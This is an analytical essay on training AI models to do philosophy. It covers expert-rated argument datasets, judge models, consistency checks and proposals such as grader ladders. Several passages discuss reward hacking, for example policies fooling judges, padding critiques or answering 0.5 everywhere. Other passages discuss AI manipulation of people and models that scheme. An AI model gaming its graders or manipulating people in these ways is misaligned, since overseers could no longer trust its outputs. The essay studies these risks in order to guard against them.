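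Mahmoud and colleagues estimated when to stop training without using another judge. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then measured the probability it assigned to those answers without the rubric. When this probability stopped rising, the panel's scores had usually stopped improving too. The method can show that the policy has learned what it can from a rubric, but not that the rubric rewards the wrong things.

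Using several judges removes the reward for fooling only one of them. This helps less when the judges share mistakes, as models from different companies often do, because training then pushes the policy towards false claims that all the judges accept.

Fresh ratings work best when people can see what has gone wrong, just as new experimental results helped to correct Lin and colleagues' predictor. If people are being fooled, they need better conditions, such as more time, the original sources, or a tool that checks the statistics. Chandna and colleagues' correction worked this way, since accuracy rose well above chance only when the policy and the reward model had the full story.

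Rewriting outputs in neutral language, as Gu and colleagues did, can remove hype before the reward model scores them, but it can't supply evidence that an argument leaves out. The small advantage they measured could also be due to chance.

### Claims that no later test will expose

All these experiments had an independent standard, such as an answer key, a gold model or a stronger judge. Without one, the training would have looked successful. Wen and colleagues would have seen only that people approved of more answers afterwards, and Yang and colleagues would have seen only that the score rose to 72%.

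In science, an experiment can eventually provide such a standard, but by then the policy may have trained on thousands of other ideas with the same fault. Unless researchers also deliberately test ideas the judge rejected, the results can reveal false ideas that the judge rated highly but not good ones that it rejected.

No later experiment will settle whether a philosophical argument is right. If philosophers approve of more and more of a policy's arguments, the policy may be getting better at philosophy or just better at persuading philosophers. A stronger judge that disagrees with them may have found a real flaw or may be biased itself. The developer therefore can't plot true reward against training time and stop at the peak. The risk of rewarding bad arguments is greatest when the arguments are unfamiliar, because the judge has had the least training on those.

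A developer could still test for some of the damage by regularly asking the policy to defend conclusions that rest on a known error, such as a misquotation or an invalid inference. If graders miss the error more often as training continues, the policy is getting better at hiding it. This test would work only for errors that someone already knows how to identify, so it would not directly measure whether graders are right to approve a new and controversial premise.

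## Can philosophical arguments be graded when their conclusions cannot?

Two philosophers who disagree about whether utilitarianism is true can still agree that a particular objection to it is bad. Cooper and colleagues built their dataset of rated arguments on the thesis that arguments are easier to evaluate than conclusions, especially alongside the claims and considerations they respond to.

A reader can assess objections to utilitarianism, the view that the right action is whichever one produces the most well-being overall, without knowing whether it is true. Suppose Alice defends utilitarianism. Bob could reply with a trolley problem, in which most people's moral judgement seems to depend on more than how many lives an action saves, or he could reply that utilitarianism has no easy way to compare outcomes that contain infinite well-being. The infinity objection hardly matters if Alice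 was only talking about finite cases. A bare trolley case adds little if she has already admitted that utilitarianism has counter-intuitive results and explained why that is acceptable. The trolley objection is more central to the theory, but it will always rest on intuition, while the infinity objection is harder to dispute.

Cooper and colleagues point out that few big philosophical debates have ended, but both sides often accept that the same arguments are important, and textbooks mostly teach arguments. This shows that philosophers agree about which arguments deserve attention. Rewarding arguments requires them to agree about how well an argument succeeds, which is harder.

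### What the experts rate

Each item in the dataset, Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), consists of a position text, a critique of it and at least one expert's ratings of the critique. The positions come from books, blogs, student coursework and other sources, and cover ethics, philosophy of mind, decision theory, politics and AI safety. The 2025 paper describes 951 critiques, about half of them written by language models. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the dataset had 560 positions, 1,461 critiques and 2,140 ratings.

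The experts give each critique seven scores between 0 and 1:

| Dimension | What the score measures |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How much of the position would fall if the claims under attack were false |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims |
| Correctness | How much of what the critique says is true |
| Clarity | How well a careful reader can pin down its meaning |
| Dead weight | How much of it contributes nothing to the argument |
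| Single issue | Whether it sticks to one objection |
| Overall | How good it is, all things considered |

Strength times centrality gives the share of the position that the critique refutes. Suppose a position holds that X and Y are independent, that each has a 50% chance of being true, and that either would make Z true. Z then has a 75% chance of being true. If X were false, that chance would drop to 50%, a fall of one-third, so the centrality of an attack on X is 1/3. A critique that halves the probability of X has a strength of 0.5, and the product is 1/6. This matches the effect on Z, whose probability falls by one-sixth, from 75% to 62.5%.

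The overall score starts from this product. Insight and good writing can raise a middling critique from 0.5 to 0.6, and a perfect refutation surrounded by errors and padding might get only 0.5.

The rubric also settles some questions that philosophers could dispute. An objection that most philosophers reject dualism gets a strength of 0, because only reasons count, not authority. A reply that a policy "could have other downsides", without naming any, will usually get 0 too, since anyone who proposed the policy already knew that. If a position has two equally plausible readings, a critique that refutes only one of them gets a very low score. These rules make ratings more consistent, but some of that consistency comes only from raters following the same rubric.

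### The Aunt Dahlia argument

Many philosophers hold that no set of purely descriptive statements can imply a moral obligation, a principle known as the is–ought gap. One position in LMCA claims to bridge it with characters from P. G. Wodehouse's comic novels:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

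The conclusion follows from the premises. On this view, both premises are descriptive, since the first reports what somebody believes and the second is about whether those beliefs are true.

According to one critique, premise 1 already contains an "ought". The word does appear there, but only as part of what Aunt Dahlia believes. People can accept that she believes this without thinking that Bertie ought to marry anyone, just as they can accept that some people believe the Earth is flat without believing it themselves. Three experts gave this critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05.

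Another critique is that the "ought" is already in premise 2. The argument works only if premise 2 implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do, which is a moral claim. The same experts gave this critique 0.95, 1 and 1.

Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, gave the first critique 0.9. In its written reasoning, it treated premise 1 as describing a belief, but then took the "ought" inside that belief to be a hidden moral premise and called this a well-known fallacy. Hiding an "ought" among the premises is a well-known fallacy, so the critique resembles a good objection, but it points to the wrong premise. Cooper and colleagues describe the mistake as fairly typical, in that the model reached a wrong verdict with little reasoning. Putting rated examples in the prompt got models to reason more thoroughly and avoid some of these failures.

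A proof checker would not have caught the flaw in the Aunt Dahlia argument, because the argument is valid and the dispute is about whether premise 2 is descriptive. *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us* (Clay, 2026) describes Pensatura, a system whose prototype uses Lean to check formalised arguments, and Lean would accept a formal version of this one. Pensatura also records each argument's premises and an explicit claim about how they support the conclusion. An objection can be made to either, which makes it easier to see what it is aimed at, but somebody still has to decide whether it succeeds.

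Even here, the experts' scores can be disputed. Philosophers have long argued about how to classify sentences such as premise 2, which imply something moral only when combined with other facts. A rater who thought premise 2 was descriptive could reasonably give the second critique a score below 1.

### How closely do the raters agree?

To compare two people's ratings of a critique, Cooper and colleagues use a weighted average of the differences between their scores. Unless the critique is very unclear, the distance is

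$$0.5\,|\Delta_{\text{overall}}| + 0.2\,|\Delta_{\text{strength} \times \text{centrality}}| + 0.1\,|\Delta_{\text{correctness}}| + 0.1\,|\Delta_{\text{clarity}}| + 0.05\,|\Delta_{\text{dead weight}}| + 0.05\,|\Delta_{\text{single issue}}|$$

where each Δ is the difference between the two people's scores. Strength and centrality appear only as a product because raters often can't say whether a critique is a weak attack on a central claim or a strong attack on a minor one.

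On the bad Aunt Dahlia critique, Opus 4's scores differed from Emery Cooper's by 0.9 on the overall score, 0.9 on the product and 1 on correctness, so the distance between them is 0.45 + 0.18 + 0.1 = 0.73. The distance between Cooper and Chi Nguyen, another rater, is only 0.045.

The table shows average distances from Cooper's first ratings, for three other raters and for GPT-5 on roughly the same critiques.

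| Other rater | Critiques | Rater's distance | GPT-5's distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caspar Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
| Alexander Kastner | 127 | 0.159 | 0.204 |
| Chi Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 | 0.211 |

People agreed with Cooper more closely than GPT-5 did, but the advantage was not huge even in 2025.

A smaller test measured the effect of discussion on ratings. Four people rated the same 52 critiques, and two more rated some of them. They then discussed their disagreements for seven or eight hours in meetings, and also in writing. They were supposed to change a rating only because of a point about the argument itself, not because others disagreed. Their initial ratings differed from the group's final average by 0.081 to 0.127, and their final ratings by 0.058 to 0.069. GPT-5's ratings differed from it by 0.169. This comparison slightly favors the people, because the average includes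 their own final ratings.

If all four main raters attended throughout, the meetings alone took more than half an hour of expert time per critique. Cooper got much of the benefit with less expert time by rechecking the ratings before any discussion, which reduced the distance from the final average from 0.123 to 0.077. Cooper could also see the best judge models' verdicts while rechecking, but they seemed to help much less than the rechecking itself.

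Most of the large disagreements arose because raters read a text differently or had different views about how much detail a refutation needs. Three remained large at the end. In one of these, the raters still found each other's readings of the text implausible.

Another critique addresses the claim that poverty doesn't make people unfree because only interference by others can do that. It compares someone born without legs to someone whose government removed their legs at birth, and argues that it would be strange to call only the second person unfree to walk. Four raters gave the critique 0.35, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78, depending partly on how compelling they found the comparison.

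The third position is that households should be moved, by force if necessary, so that every district matches the country's ethnic proportions. The critique is that people have a right to choose where and with whom they live. The critique's overall scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.70. Anyone who proposes forced relocation presumably knows that it limits people's choices, and the raters disagreed about how much this should count against the critique.

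The most direct evidence for the thesis is a critique whose strength the raters largely agreed on, even though some accepted its conclusion and others rejected it. But this is one case, and Cooper and colleagues did not measure how much the raters disagreed about conclusions in general. The test shows that a few careful people can come to agree on the quality of most arguments, but not how much harder it would have been for them to agree on the answers.

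It also doesn't show that other philosophers would give similar ratings. The raters worked on the same project, and Cooper and colleagues accept that a different group might have produced different results. The dataset also depends heavily on Cooper, who rated 946 of the original 951 critiques and all but 16 of the 1,461 in the later version. There are 2,140 ratings in total, so at most 679 critiques have a second rating, and more than half have only one. A judge trained on LMCA will mostly learn to predict Cooper's ratings, much as TIGER's reward models learned one researcher's taste. Cooper's ratings are far more careful than a quick score for how much someone likes an idea, but care doesn't remove any bias that Cooper is unaware of.

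### Training a judge on the ratings

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* (2026) reports an attempt to use these ratings to train a judge that could supply a reward. The judge is Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small open model. It reads a position and a critique and, without writing out any reasoning, assigns a probability to each digit from 0 to 9. Its rating is the average of the digits, weighted by those probabilities. If it gives 7 a probability of 60% and 8 a probability of 40%, the rating is 7.4. This method is fast and always gives the same rating for the same text. It also requires only ratings from experts. Training the judge to reason in writing would require examples of good reasoning, which take experts much longer to produce.

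The researchers measure how well the judge ranks critiques of the same position. The error for a pair is 0 if the judge orders it as the expert does, the gap between the expert's two scores if the judge reverses it, and half that gap if the judge gives a tie. Reversing Cooper's order for the two Aunt Dahlia critiques would give an error of 1, while reversing two critiques with scores of 0.45 and 0.43 would give an error of only 0.02. The researchers average the errors over pairs and then over positions. Random ratings had an error of 0.173 in the original paper, so an error of 0.08 is still almost half that of random ratings. This is a sensible measure for a future reward, because GRPO also depends only on differences between outputs for the same prompt.

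Before training, the model did almost as well without written reasoning (0.1082) as with it (0.0997), where lower is better. Claude Opus 4.8's score worsened more without written reasoning, from 0.0501 to 0.0651.

Training adds a small set of extra weights to the model and adjusts them to bring its digit probabilities closer to a target. If y is the expert's score on the digit scale, the target probability of digit k is

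$$q_k = \frac{e^{-(k-y)^2/2\sigma^2}}{\sum_{j=0}^{9} e^{-(j-y)^2/2\sigma^2}}$$

where σ sets how far the target spreads. When y is 7, most of the probability goes to 7 and some to 6 and 8, which reflects the fact that an expert who chose 7 could easily have chosen a neighbouring score. Training on the average alone would have let the judge rate a mediocre critique by putting half its probability on 0 and half on 9.

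The researchers divided the data into training and test sets in five different ways, and the judge improved on the test set every time. On average it closed about half the gap to Opus 4.8. They then trained for longer on one of the five splits:

| Ranking error on one split | Before training | 3 passes through the data | 12 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.1106 | 0.0758 | 0.0532 |
| Mandarin translation | 0.0980 | 0.0835 | 0.0547 |

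The longer run halved the error using 262 critiques, although the result for 12 passes comes from a single split. At 5 to 15 minutes per short critique, one expert could rate that many in 22 to 66 hours. Such a large improvement from so few ratings suggests that the model already had much of the relevant ability and mainly learned from the ratings which standard to apply.

Most of the improvement came from recognising bad critiques. On one test set, the researchers looked at 100 critiques that the expert had scored at 0.1 or below. The untrained model gave 0.9 or more to 29% of those written by models and 10% of those written by people. After training, it gave none of them such a score. The untrained model may have scored fluent, confident writing as if it were good reasoning. How Cooper and colleagues built the dataset could also explain part of the difference, because they used judge models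 to choose which generated critiques to include and deliberately kept some that those judges had overrated.

A judge could do well on LMCA by using style to work out who wrote each critique, because model-written critiques are disproportionately weak and the long ones by Cooper and colleagues are almost always strong. The researchers therefore tested the judge on reworded critiques and on Mandarin translations. It kept its advantage over the untrained model on the reworded critiques, but on the translations it did worse than the untrained model on two of the five splits after three passes. The longer run suggests that more training might fix this.

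These tests make it unlikely that the judge relies on particular phrases, but the researchers acknowledge that they can't rule out cues that survive rewording. Length could be one, since a long critique usually stays long in translation. A preference for length might do little harm when the judge rates existing critiques, but a policy in training could exploit it by padding its critiques.

Nobody appears to have published results from training a policy against this judge. The researchers call this training a natural next step and expect reward hacking to be a major challenge. A policy trained this way would learn to write objections to other people's positions, which is only part of philosophy. The judge has no ratings from which to learn what makes a new theory worth defending.

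People also disagree about whether to take that step. Cooper and colleagues want models to reason better about conceptual questions partly so that the models can help reduce the risks of AI. *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning* (williawa, 2026) argues that today's somewhat misaligned models don't scheme (secretly work towards goals of their own) largely because they are weak at this kind of reasoning. On that view, a reward that made models better at philosophy would remove a safeguard.

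### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

Cooper and colleagues also combine LMCA with two other tests in the Conceptual Reasoning Index. LMCA makes up 60% of the index. ACCoRD, a test of consistency, and DTBench, a test of decision theory, make up 20% each. Random guessing scores 0, and the highest possible score is 100.

The research organisation Epoch AI explains that the LMCA part is the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average ratings, multiplied by 100. A judge that rated every critique 0.2 too high would therefore lose no points. This is reasonable for a test of judgement, since a judge's general generosity is weak evidence of how well it understands the arguments.

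The experts' ratings contain noise, so even an ideal judge would not match them perfectly. Cooper and colleagues estimate from the agreement between raters that such a judge would score about 85 on LMCA. The other two tests have a ceiling at or near 100, which puts the ceiling for the index at

$$0.6 \times 85 + 0.2 \times 100 + 0.2 \times 100 = 91$$

A judge trained to score well above 85 on LMCA would be learning the raters' quirks and slips as well as their judgement.

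On 10 August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score on the index, 73.6, with a margin of error of 2.1 points. Scores had risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024, and several stronger models have come out since that date in August, so the best score is probably higher now. Cooper and colleagues loosely estimated that LMCA would stop distinguishing between the best models about a year after they published the index.

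DTBench covers situations in which a decision is evidence about what similar agents will do, or about what someone has predicted. In Newcomb's problem, the classic case, you can take either a closed box or both that box and an open one containing $1,000. A very reliable predictor has put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted you would take only that box, and nothing otherwise.

Evidential decision theory recommends the option with the best expected result, given that you choose it. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, taking only the closed box yields $990,000 on average and taking both boxes yields $11,000, so the theory recommends the first. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, because your choice can't change what is already in the closed box and the open one adds $1,000. We can calculate which option each theory recommends, but philosophers still disagree about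 which theory to follow.

DTBench has 407 multiple-choice questions with correct answers, which a second expert checked, and 130 about a model's attitudes, such as whether it would take one box or two in Newcomb's problem. Epoch AI notes that only the first group counts towards the score. Guessing gets 40% of those questions right, and Claude Fable 5 got 98%. A verifiable reward is therefore possible for this part of philosophy, but the best models have little left to learn from it. A model could also answer all 407 questions correctly and still have poor reasons for preferring one decision theory to another.

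### What consistency can and cannot detect

ACCoRD asks separate copies of a model related questions and checks whether the answers are consistent with each other, so it needs no expert opinion about the answers. Models generated almost 14,000 such checks, of 18 types, and the index uses 567 that the researchers reviewed themselves.

One type asks for the probability of a claim A and for the probability that A and another claim B are both true. Either B is true or it isn't, so

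$$P(A) = P(A \text{ and } B) + P(A \text{ and not } B)$$

The last term can't be negative, so P(A and B) can never be greater than P(A). Let A be the claim that insects can feel pain and B the claim that farming insects is wrong, and suppose three models give these invented answers:

| Model | P(A) | P(A and B) | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.30 | 0.40 | No |
| Second | 0.30 | 0.20 | Yes |
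| Third | 0.95 | 0.90 | Yes |

A grader can see that the first model has made a mistake without knowing anything about insects. Fixing it requires changing one or more of the model's numbers by a total of at least 0.10. The second and third models both pass, although they give very different answers about whether insects feel pain.

A model could pass any number of consistency checks and still be wrong about every disputed question in ethics. Suppose it takes a complete description of the world that doesn't contradict itself, and gives probability 1 to every claim in it and 0 to every claim it rules out. Its answers will obey all the laws of probability, however many questions it is asked. But there are a great many such descriptions, and at most one is correct.

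Consistency would also be an easy reward to exploit. A policy could answer 0.5 to everything, which satisfies the rule above and the rule that the probabilities of a claim and its negation add up to 1. Asking about three mutually exclusive claims would reveal this, because their probabilities would add up to 1.5. Using many types of check makes such shortcuts harder.

The checks could still save experts some time. An expert who sees the first model's 0.30 and 0.40 side by side knows that at least one of those answers rests on a mistake, and can start by reading the reasoning behind both.

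## What should a reward for philosophy aim at when philosophers disagree?

In 2020, PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, surveyed 1,785 philosophers about their views. The table gives four results from PhilPapers' *Survey Results* and leaves out less common answers. Respondents could choose more than one moral theory.

| Question | Share who accept or lean towards each answer |
|---|---|
| What should you do in Newcomb's problem? | Take two boxes 39%, take one box 31% |
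| Which moral theory is right? | Virtue ethics 37%, deontology 32%, consequentialism 31% |
| Is moral realism true? | Yes 62%, no 26% |
| Is relying on intuition one of the most useful methods? | Yes 49%, no 29% |

Virtue ethics starts from good character, deontology from duties and consequentialism from results. Moral realism is roughly the view that there are moral facts that don't depend on anyone's opinion. The last row may matter most for training, because it shows that philosophers disagree about methods as well as answers. If they disagreed only about answers, a developer could still reward the method they all used.

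Philosophers agree on some things. About 80% accept that there is a world outside our minds and that we can know about it, and only 4% think philosophy has made no progress. But rewarding a model for saying that the outside world exists would achieve little, because it doesn't need much training to say so.

### Agreement, skill and truth

A reward could aim at agreement with experts, skill in argument, or truth. Suppose a policy writes a new argument for taking only the closed box in Newcomb's problem.

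A developer who wants to reward agreement first has to choose the experts. If the reward is the share of philosophers who accept the conclusion, the new argument gets 0.31 and any argument for two boxes gets 0.39. The LessWrong post *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* reports shares of 21% and 73% among the 48 decision theorists who answered. It also calls the decision theorists "astonishingly wrong", so even a large majority of specialists doesn't settle whom the policy should copy.

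The size of the majority does not affect the advantages in GRPO. If two of four essays defend taking one box and two defend taking both, the two-box essays get advantages of +1 and the others get −1, whether the experts split 39 to 31 or 73 to 21. Either group of experts would therefore train the policy to recommend two boxes, regardless of the quality of the new argument.

To reward skill, a grader asks whether the argument gives two-boxers a reason they haven't already answered. In the comments on *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct*, a LessWrong post from April 2026, one reader objects to two-boxing on the grounds that people who take one box end up richer. Another replies that the problem more or less states this, so anyone surprised that two-boxers accept it has probably misunderstood them. Their reason for taking both boxes is that the choice can't change what is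 already inside. Graders on both sides could agree that an argument that ignores this reason is weak, much as LMCA's raters agreed about most critiques.

A reward for truth would be 1 if taking one box in Newcomb's problem is the rational choice and 0 if it isn't. Nobody can calculate that reward, and even if somebody could, it would give a brilliant argument and a lucky guess the same score for the same conclusion.

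Kaufman (2026), in *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers*, argues that truth is the wrong aim. Kaufman writes that there has been credible disagreement on every major philosophical question for millennia, and that philosophy will never produce a "pile of truths" that everyone accepts. On this view, philosophy is more like literature, and it matters whose outlook and voice a work expresses, which no reward based only on the text could measure.

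Kaufman's readers gave two good replies. One was that the lasting disagreement is partly a selection effect, because questions tend to leave philosophy as people make progress on them, as the question of whether matter is made of atoms did. The other, from A. B. Jimenez-Cordero, was that philosophers accumulate results about arguments even when they can't say which theory is true. Behaviourists, for example, hold that being in pain is being disposed to behave in certain ways. Hilary Putnam imagined "super-spartans", who feel pain but never show it, and behaviourists have had to answer this objection ever since. A reward for skill could encourage objections like Putnam's without anyone first deciding whether behaviourism is false.

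### What people would endorse on reflection

In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (January 2026), Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, proposes a target somewhere between current opinion and truth. The target is "human-like" philosophy, by which he means the sort that humans would endorse on reflection.

The proposal starts from the idea that philosophy is useful for applying concepts learned from familiar cases to unfamiliar ones. Carlsmith's example is whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. Our existing moral practices may not determine a single correct answer, but we may still care that an AI extends them as we would. Teaching an AI to do this could be more like bringing someone up in a culture than like teaching them physics.

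Carlsmith divides the problem into capability and disposition. A system that is better than people at everything will also be better at this kind of philosophy, so Carlsmith expects capability to arrive eventually without special effort, although how soon may matter. The bigger problem is disposition, or getting the system to use the ability. The small judge model provides some support for the claim about capability. It improved greatly after training on a few hundred LMCA ratings, probably because it had much of the ability already.

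The hardest example is manipulation. Suppose an AI can predict that you will say yes to one wording of a question and no to another. It can't find out which wording is manipulative just by asking you, because your answer will also depend on how it words that question. Carlsmith thinks that systematic manipulation by AI could be catastrophic, whereas people get many other philosophical questions wrong without catastrophe.

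Carlsmith accepts that philosophy may be unusually hard to grade. Developers can test a long-range forecasting method on shorter or older forecasts whose outcomes are known, but ethical questions never have such outcomes. He recommends several partial remedies, including expert grading, AI help with grading, and tools for inspecting how a model reasons. He also recommends training on good examples of people applying a concept to a real case, rather than on the broad theoretical arguments found in most academic papers.

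Wei Dai, who has long written about AI and philosophy, raised the most difficult objection in a reply to Carlsmith's essay. Philosophers disagree so much, he argued, that much of human philosophy and many human ways of doing it must be wrong. A developer then has to impose one tradition on everyone, reproduce all the traditions, mistakes included, or find some compromise.

Carlsmith's essay treats "whose version of philosophy?" as the same kind of question as whose values an AI should serve, and takes no strong position on either. That is reasonable in a general description of the problem, but a company that trains one model for everybody has to turn people's judgements into a single score for each output. If one-boxers and two-boxers still disagreed after long reflection, the company could not use "what humans would endorse" to decide whether an essay defending one-boxing should score higher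 than one defending two-boxing.

### Would anyone notice bad philosophy?

Wei Dai (2024) also doubts that capability will arrive in time. *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* compares AI doing philosophy with AI drawing hands, which the image generators of the time often gave four or six fingers. Good training examples were scarce in both cases, but developers could photograph more hands, they understood how hands work, and anyone could spot a sixth finger. Nobody can quickly produce large amounts of excellent new philosophy, explain exactly what makes it excellent, or easily tell whether a model is getting better at it.

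Image generators got much better at drawing hands, as Wei Dai later noted in a comment. This fits the comparison, in which hands were a problem that would probably not be very hard to solve in the longer run, partly because people can easily recognise the mistakes.

A commenter asked why models wouldn't learn philosophy the usual way, from existing books and human feedback, and argued that if they failed to, people would notice and wouldn't trust them with important decisions. The commenter also didn't think philosophy was special, since an AI could also propose economic policies that look good but are bad. Wei Dai answered that a country can probably recover from bad economic policies, but people might use new technology to lock in their current values permanently. Dai added that AIs might become so persuasive that people couldn't defend themselves against bad philosophical arguments.

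That answer explains why failure would matter more in philosophy, but not why ordinary training would fail. The evidence since 2024 partly supports the commenter on that point, because models have become much better at predicting how experts rate philosophical critiques, so people can detect some kinds of progress. In the 2026 reply to Carlsmith, Wei Dai raised the narrower worry that a model might seem competent while missing important parts of human philosophy. A test like LMCA can't rule this out because it contains only objections to existing positions, and a model could do very well on it without noticing that everyone was asking the wrong question.

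### Graders who train their successors

The most detailed optimistic case is *Can AI do philosophy?* (July 2026), a guest essay for the research organisation Forethought by a blogger who uses the name Bentham's Bulldog. The blogger puts the odds at about 60% that people could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions. The estimate has no timeframe.

The essay argues that people already know things they can't directly check, such as that stars still exist after moving beyond the part of the universe we can see. Evolution didn't select our ancestors for philosophy, so this knowledge must have come from more general abilities, which AIs could also acquire. A reader commenting on Forethought's site objected that we believe in those stars because of physics, which rests on many observations. This objection weakens the example, because the example supports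 trusting well-tested theories beyond what we can see, and nobody has a comparably well-tested theory of ethics.

The essay also proposes an "escalating ladder" of graders:

1. Human philosophers grade AIs on how well they reason, and developers use the grades to improve the AIs.
2. The improved AIs, now somewhat better than most philosophers, grade the next generation.
3. Each new generation grades the one after it.

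The graders reward competence rather than agreement, although a sufficiently absurd conclusion can count as evidence of bad reasoning. The ladder works only if graders can recognise philosophy better than their own. Bentham's Bulldog thinks they can, because recognising that the moral philosopher Derek Parfit was very good is easier than writing like him.

The reader who objected to the example of the stars also found this "not at all obvious". The Parfit example is weaker than it looks, because a reader today can draw on decades of other philosophers' replies. It would be harder to recognise the quality of an unsigned page of Parfit among 500 fluent imitations. The essay accepts that the ability to recognise better work might fail beyond some level.

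Small biases could also accumulate from one generation to the next. Suppose graders try to be neutral but find a good utilitarian argument slightly more impressive than an equally good Kantian one. If this multiplies the odds of a utilitarian successor by 1.5 in each generation, even odds become 58 to 1 after ten generations, or a probability of about 98%.

Bentham's Bulldog suggests training several lines of AIs and trusting them where they converge. But if all the lines began with grades from the same philosophers, a bias in those grades could also make them converge. Convergence would be better evidence if the lines started from philosophers who disagreed. Bentham's Bulldog also admits that there may be nothing to converge on, because the ideal Kantian might be no better or worse a philosopher than the ideal utilitarian.

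### Testing rules on questions with answers

In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, the researcher Carl Shulman suggested writing down rules of good reasoning, training AIs to follow them, and measuring which rules lead to correct answers on questions whose answers can be checked. The AIs would then apply the most successful rules to philosophy, without needing philosophers to grade it.

One such rule is to say what you expect to find before looking at the data. Shulman says that only about half the studies in prestigious journals replicate, but that most do when the journal accepted them based on their plans, before anyone knew the results. That is good evidence for the rule, which isn't specific to any subject.

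Shulman wants the set of rules to be as small and simple as possible, because a huge set could list the answer to every test question. Researchers should also train an AI to deceive people while obeying the rules, to see whether the rules stop it. A very hard test would be to give an AI only what people knew in 1900 and see whether it could predict quantum mechanics. But there are few independent questions of that size. For example, an AI that has trained on the right answer about quantum mechanics has also learned something about whether nuclear weapons are possible.

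Bentham's Bulldog calls this arguably the most promising plan. He describes a version in which several superintelligent AIs reason in different ways, with some giving more weight to intuitions, for instance, and others to simplicity. Developers find out which AIs do best in mathematics, science and forecasting, and then ask those AIs about philosophy.

The main objection, which the essay raises, is that the two kinds of question may need different reasoning. A preference for simple theories has worked well in physics. In ethics, the same preference would favor utilitarianism, which has one basic principle. Opponents of utilitarianism would reply that there is no reason to expect morality to be simple, and the preference's success in physics can't show whether they are right.

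Newcomb's problem shows that a checkable test can still favor one side of a philosophical dispute. A developer could set up a tournament with real money and a reliable predictor, and anyone could check that the AIs that took one box earned more. But two-boxers already accept that one-boxers earn more, and deny that this makes taking one box rational. If the developer counts the winnings as a measure of good reasoning, they have assumed from the start that the two-boxers are wrong.

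In the comments, a Forethought reader argued that developers should correct for such differences by thinking carefully. They could ask whether a rule is plausible in itself, as well as whether it has worked elsewhere. Bentham's Bulldog partly agreed, and suggested also testing the AIs on philosophical questions where we are confident of the answer.

It is hard to say which questions those are. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, a researcher puts Beauty to sleep and tosses a coin. She wakes once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and the second time she doesn't remember the first. When she wakes, what probability should she give to heads? Bentham's Bulldog claims to know that the answer is one-third. A commenter on the Williamson post cites people who insist on one-third as an example of how easily philosophers get stuck in wrong answers.

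Shulman's plan looks more useful for the factual parts of moral disputes. As Shulman points out, people who wanted to keep women out of professions made many false claims about what would happen if women were allowed in. Rules that reliably expose bad factual reasoning could have done a lot of good in that dispute, even if they couldn't show whether deontology is true.

### If philosophy is one more science

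Timothy Williamson, a former professor of logic at Oxford, holds that philosophy differs from the sciences no more than the sciences differ from one another. On this view, philosophers seek knowledge, use methods similar to other researchers', and make progress through many small contributions rather than a few great visions. *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* concludes from this that AIs that can automate the other sciences could also automate philosophy. Thousands of copies could work on small problems at once.

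The post nonetheless concludes, without much confidence, that Wei Dai is more likely to be right. The first commenter asks why, if philosophy is just another science, we understand its methods so much less well. Mathematics has formal logic and set theory, and science has Solomonoff induction, an idealised rule for learning from data that favours simpler explanations. These are imperfect, but philosophy has nothing comparable.

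Even if Williamson is right about methods, a developer would still need a reward. AIs have improved at mathematics and experimental science partly because proof checkers and experiments could reveal their mistakes. On Williamson's view, theoretical physics may be closer to philosophy than to experimental physics, which would make it a better comparison. If training can produce good theoretical physics where no experiment is available, that would be real evidence that it can produce good philosophy, and much stronger evidence than success in chemistry.

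### Does it matter who wrote the argument?

None of these proposals for judging philosophy takes authorship into account. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel thinks authorship matters and journals should reject papers written by AI. Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (July 2026) reprints the main argument. Readers have limited time and expertise, so they need evidence about which arguments deserve attention. If an expert chose every word, that is some evidence that the argument is worth reading, and Schwitzgebel thinks it is better evidence than a language model's authorship, even when the text is identical.

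Schwitzgebel doesn't deny that a sound argument is sound whoever wrote it. Dale Miller replied that publication in *Ethics*, a leading journal, is such strong evidence of a paper's quality that it hardly matters whether a human wrote it. Another commenter answered that papers vary a lot, even in top journals, and that the author has usually thought about the topic far more than the reviewers have. Eli Alshanetsky agreed with Schwitzgebel about the value of an expert's words but pointed out that journals can't verify who chose them. A ban would therefore rely on trust and guesswork.

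In *Why journal editors should stop policing authorship*, Schuklenk (2026), who has edited the journal *Bioethics* for 25 years, argues that reviewers should judge only the work, as they already do when a journal hides authors' names. Schuklenk says a journal needs a person who vouches for the paper's claims and sources and accepts the consequences if they are false.

Authorship can't help GRPO choose between outputs, because the same policy wrote all of them. But Schwitzgebel's argument does suggest that grading them will take a lot of work. A reviewer who trusts a human author can assume that a difficult passage probably makes sense, but no one vouches for each of the 512,000 outputs in a modest training run, so a grader has to check. Schwitzgebel also warns that people who read a finished text tend to accept words that are only roughly right. Graders may do the same, which is another reason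 to doubt that recognising good philosophy is as easy as the ladder requires.

The comments ended in a dispute about whether anyone can check philosophy. Matthew Braham pointed out that when a mathematician used Claude to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, other mathematicians started checking it, and he asked why philosophers should behave differently. Patrick Lin replied that people can debate most philosophical claims but can't check them in a way that produces a clear consensus. Braham answered that philosophers do check some things, such as whether two principles are equivalent or whether a theory collapses into the one it was meant to replace.

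These would be good places to start rewarding skill, because a grader can assess them without choosing a moral theory. But to check another of Braham's examples, that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is", philosophers would first have to agree on which premises of the Aunt Dahlia argument are purely descriptive.

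## Does training on checkable tasks improve work that cannot be checked?

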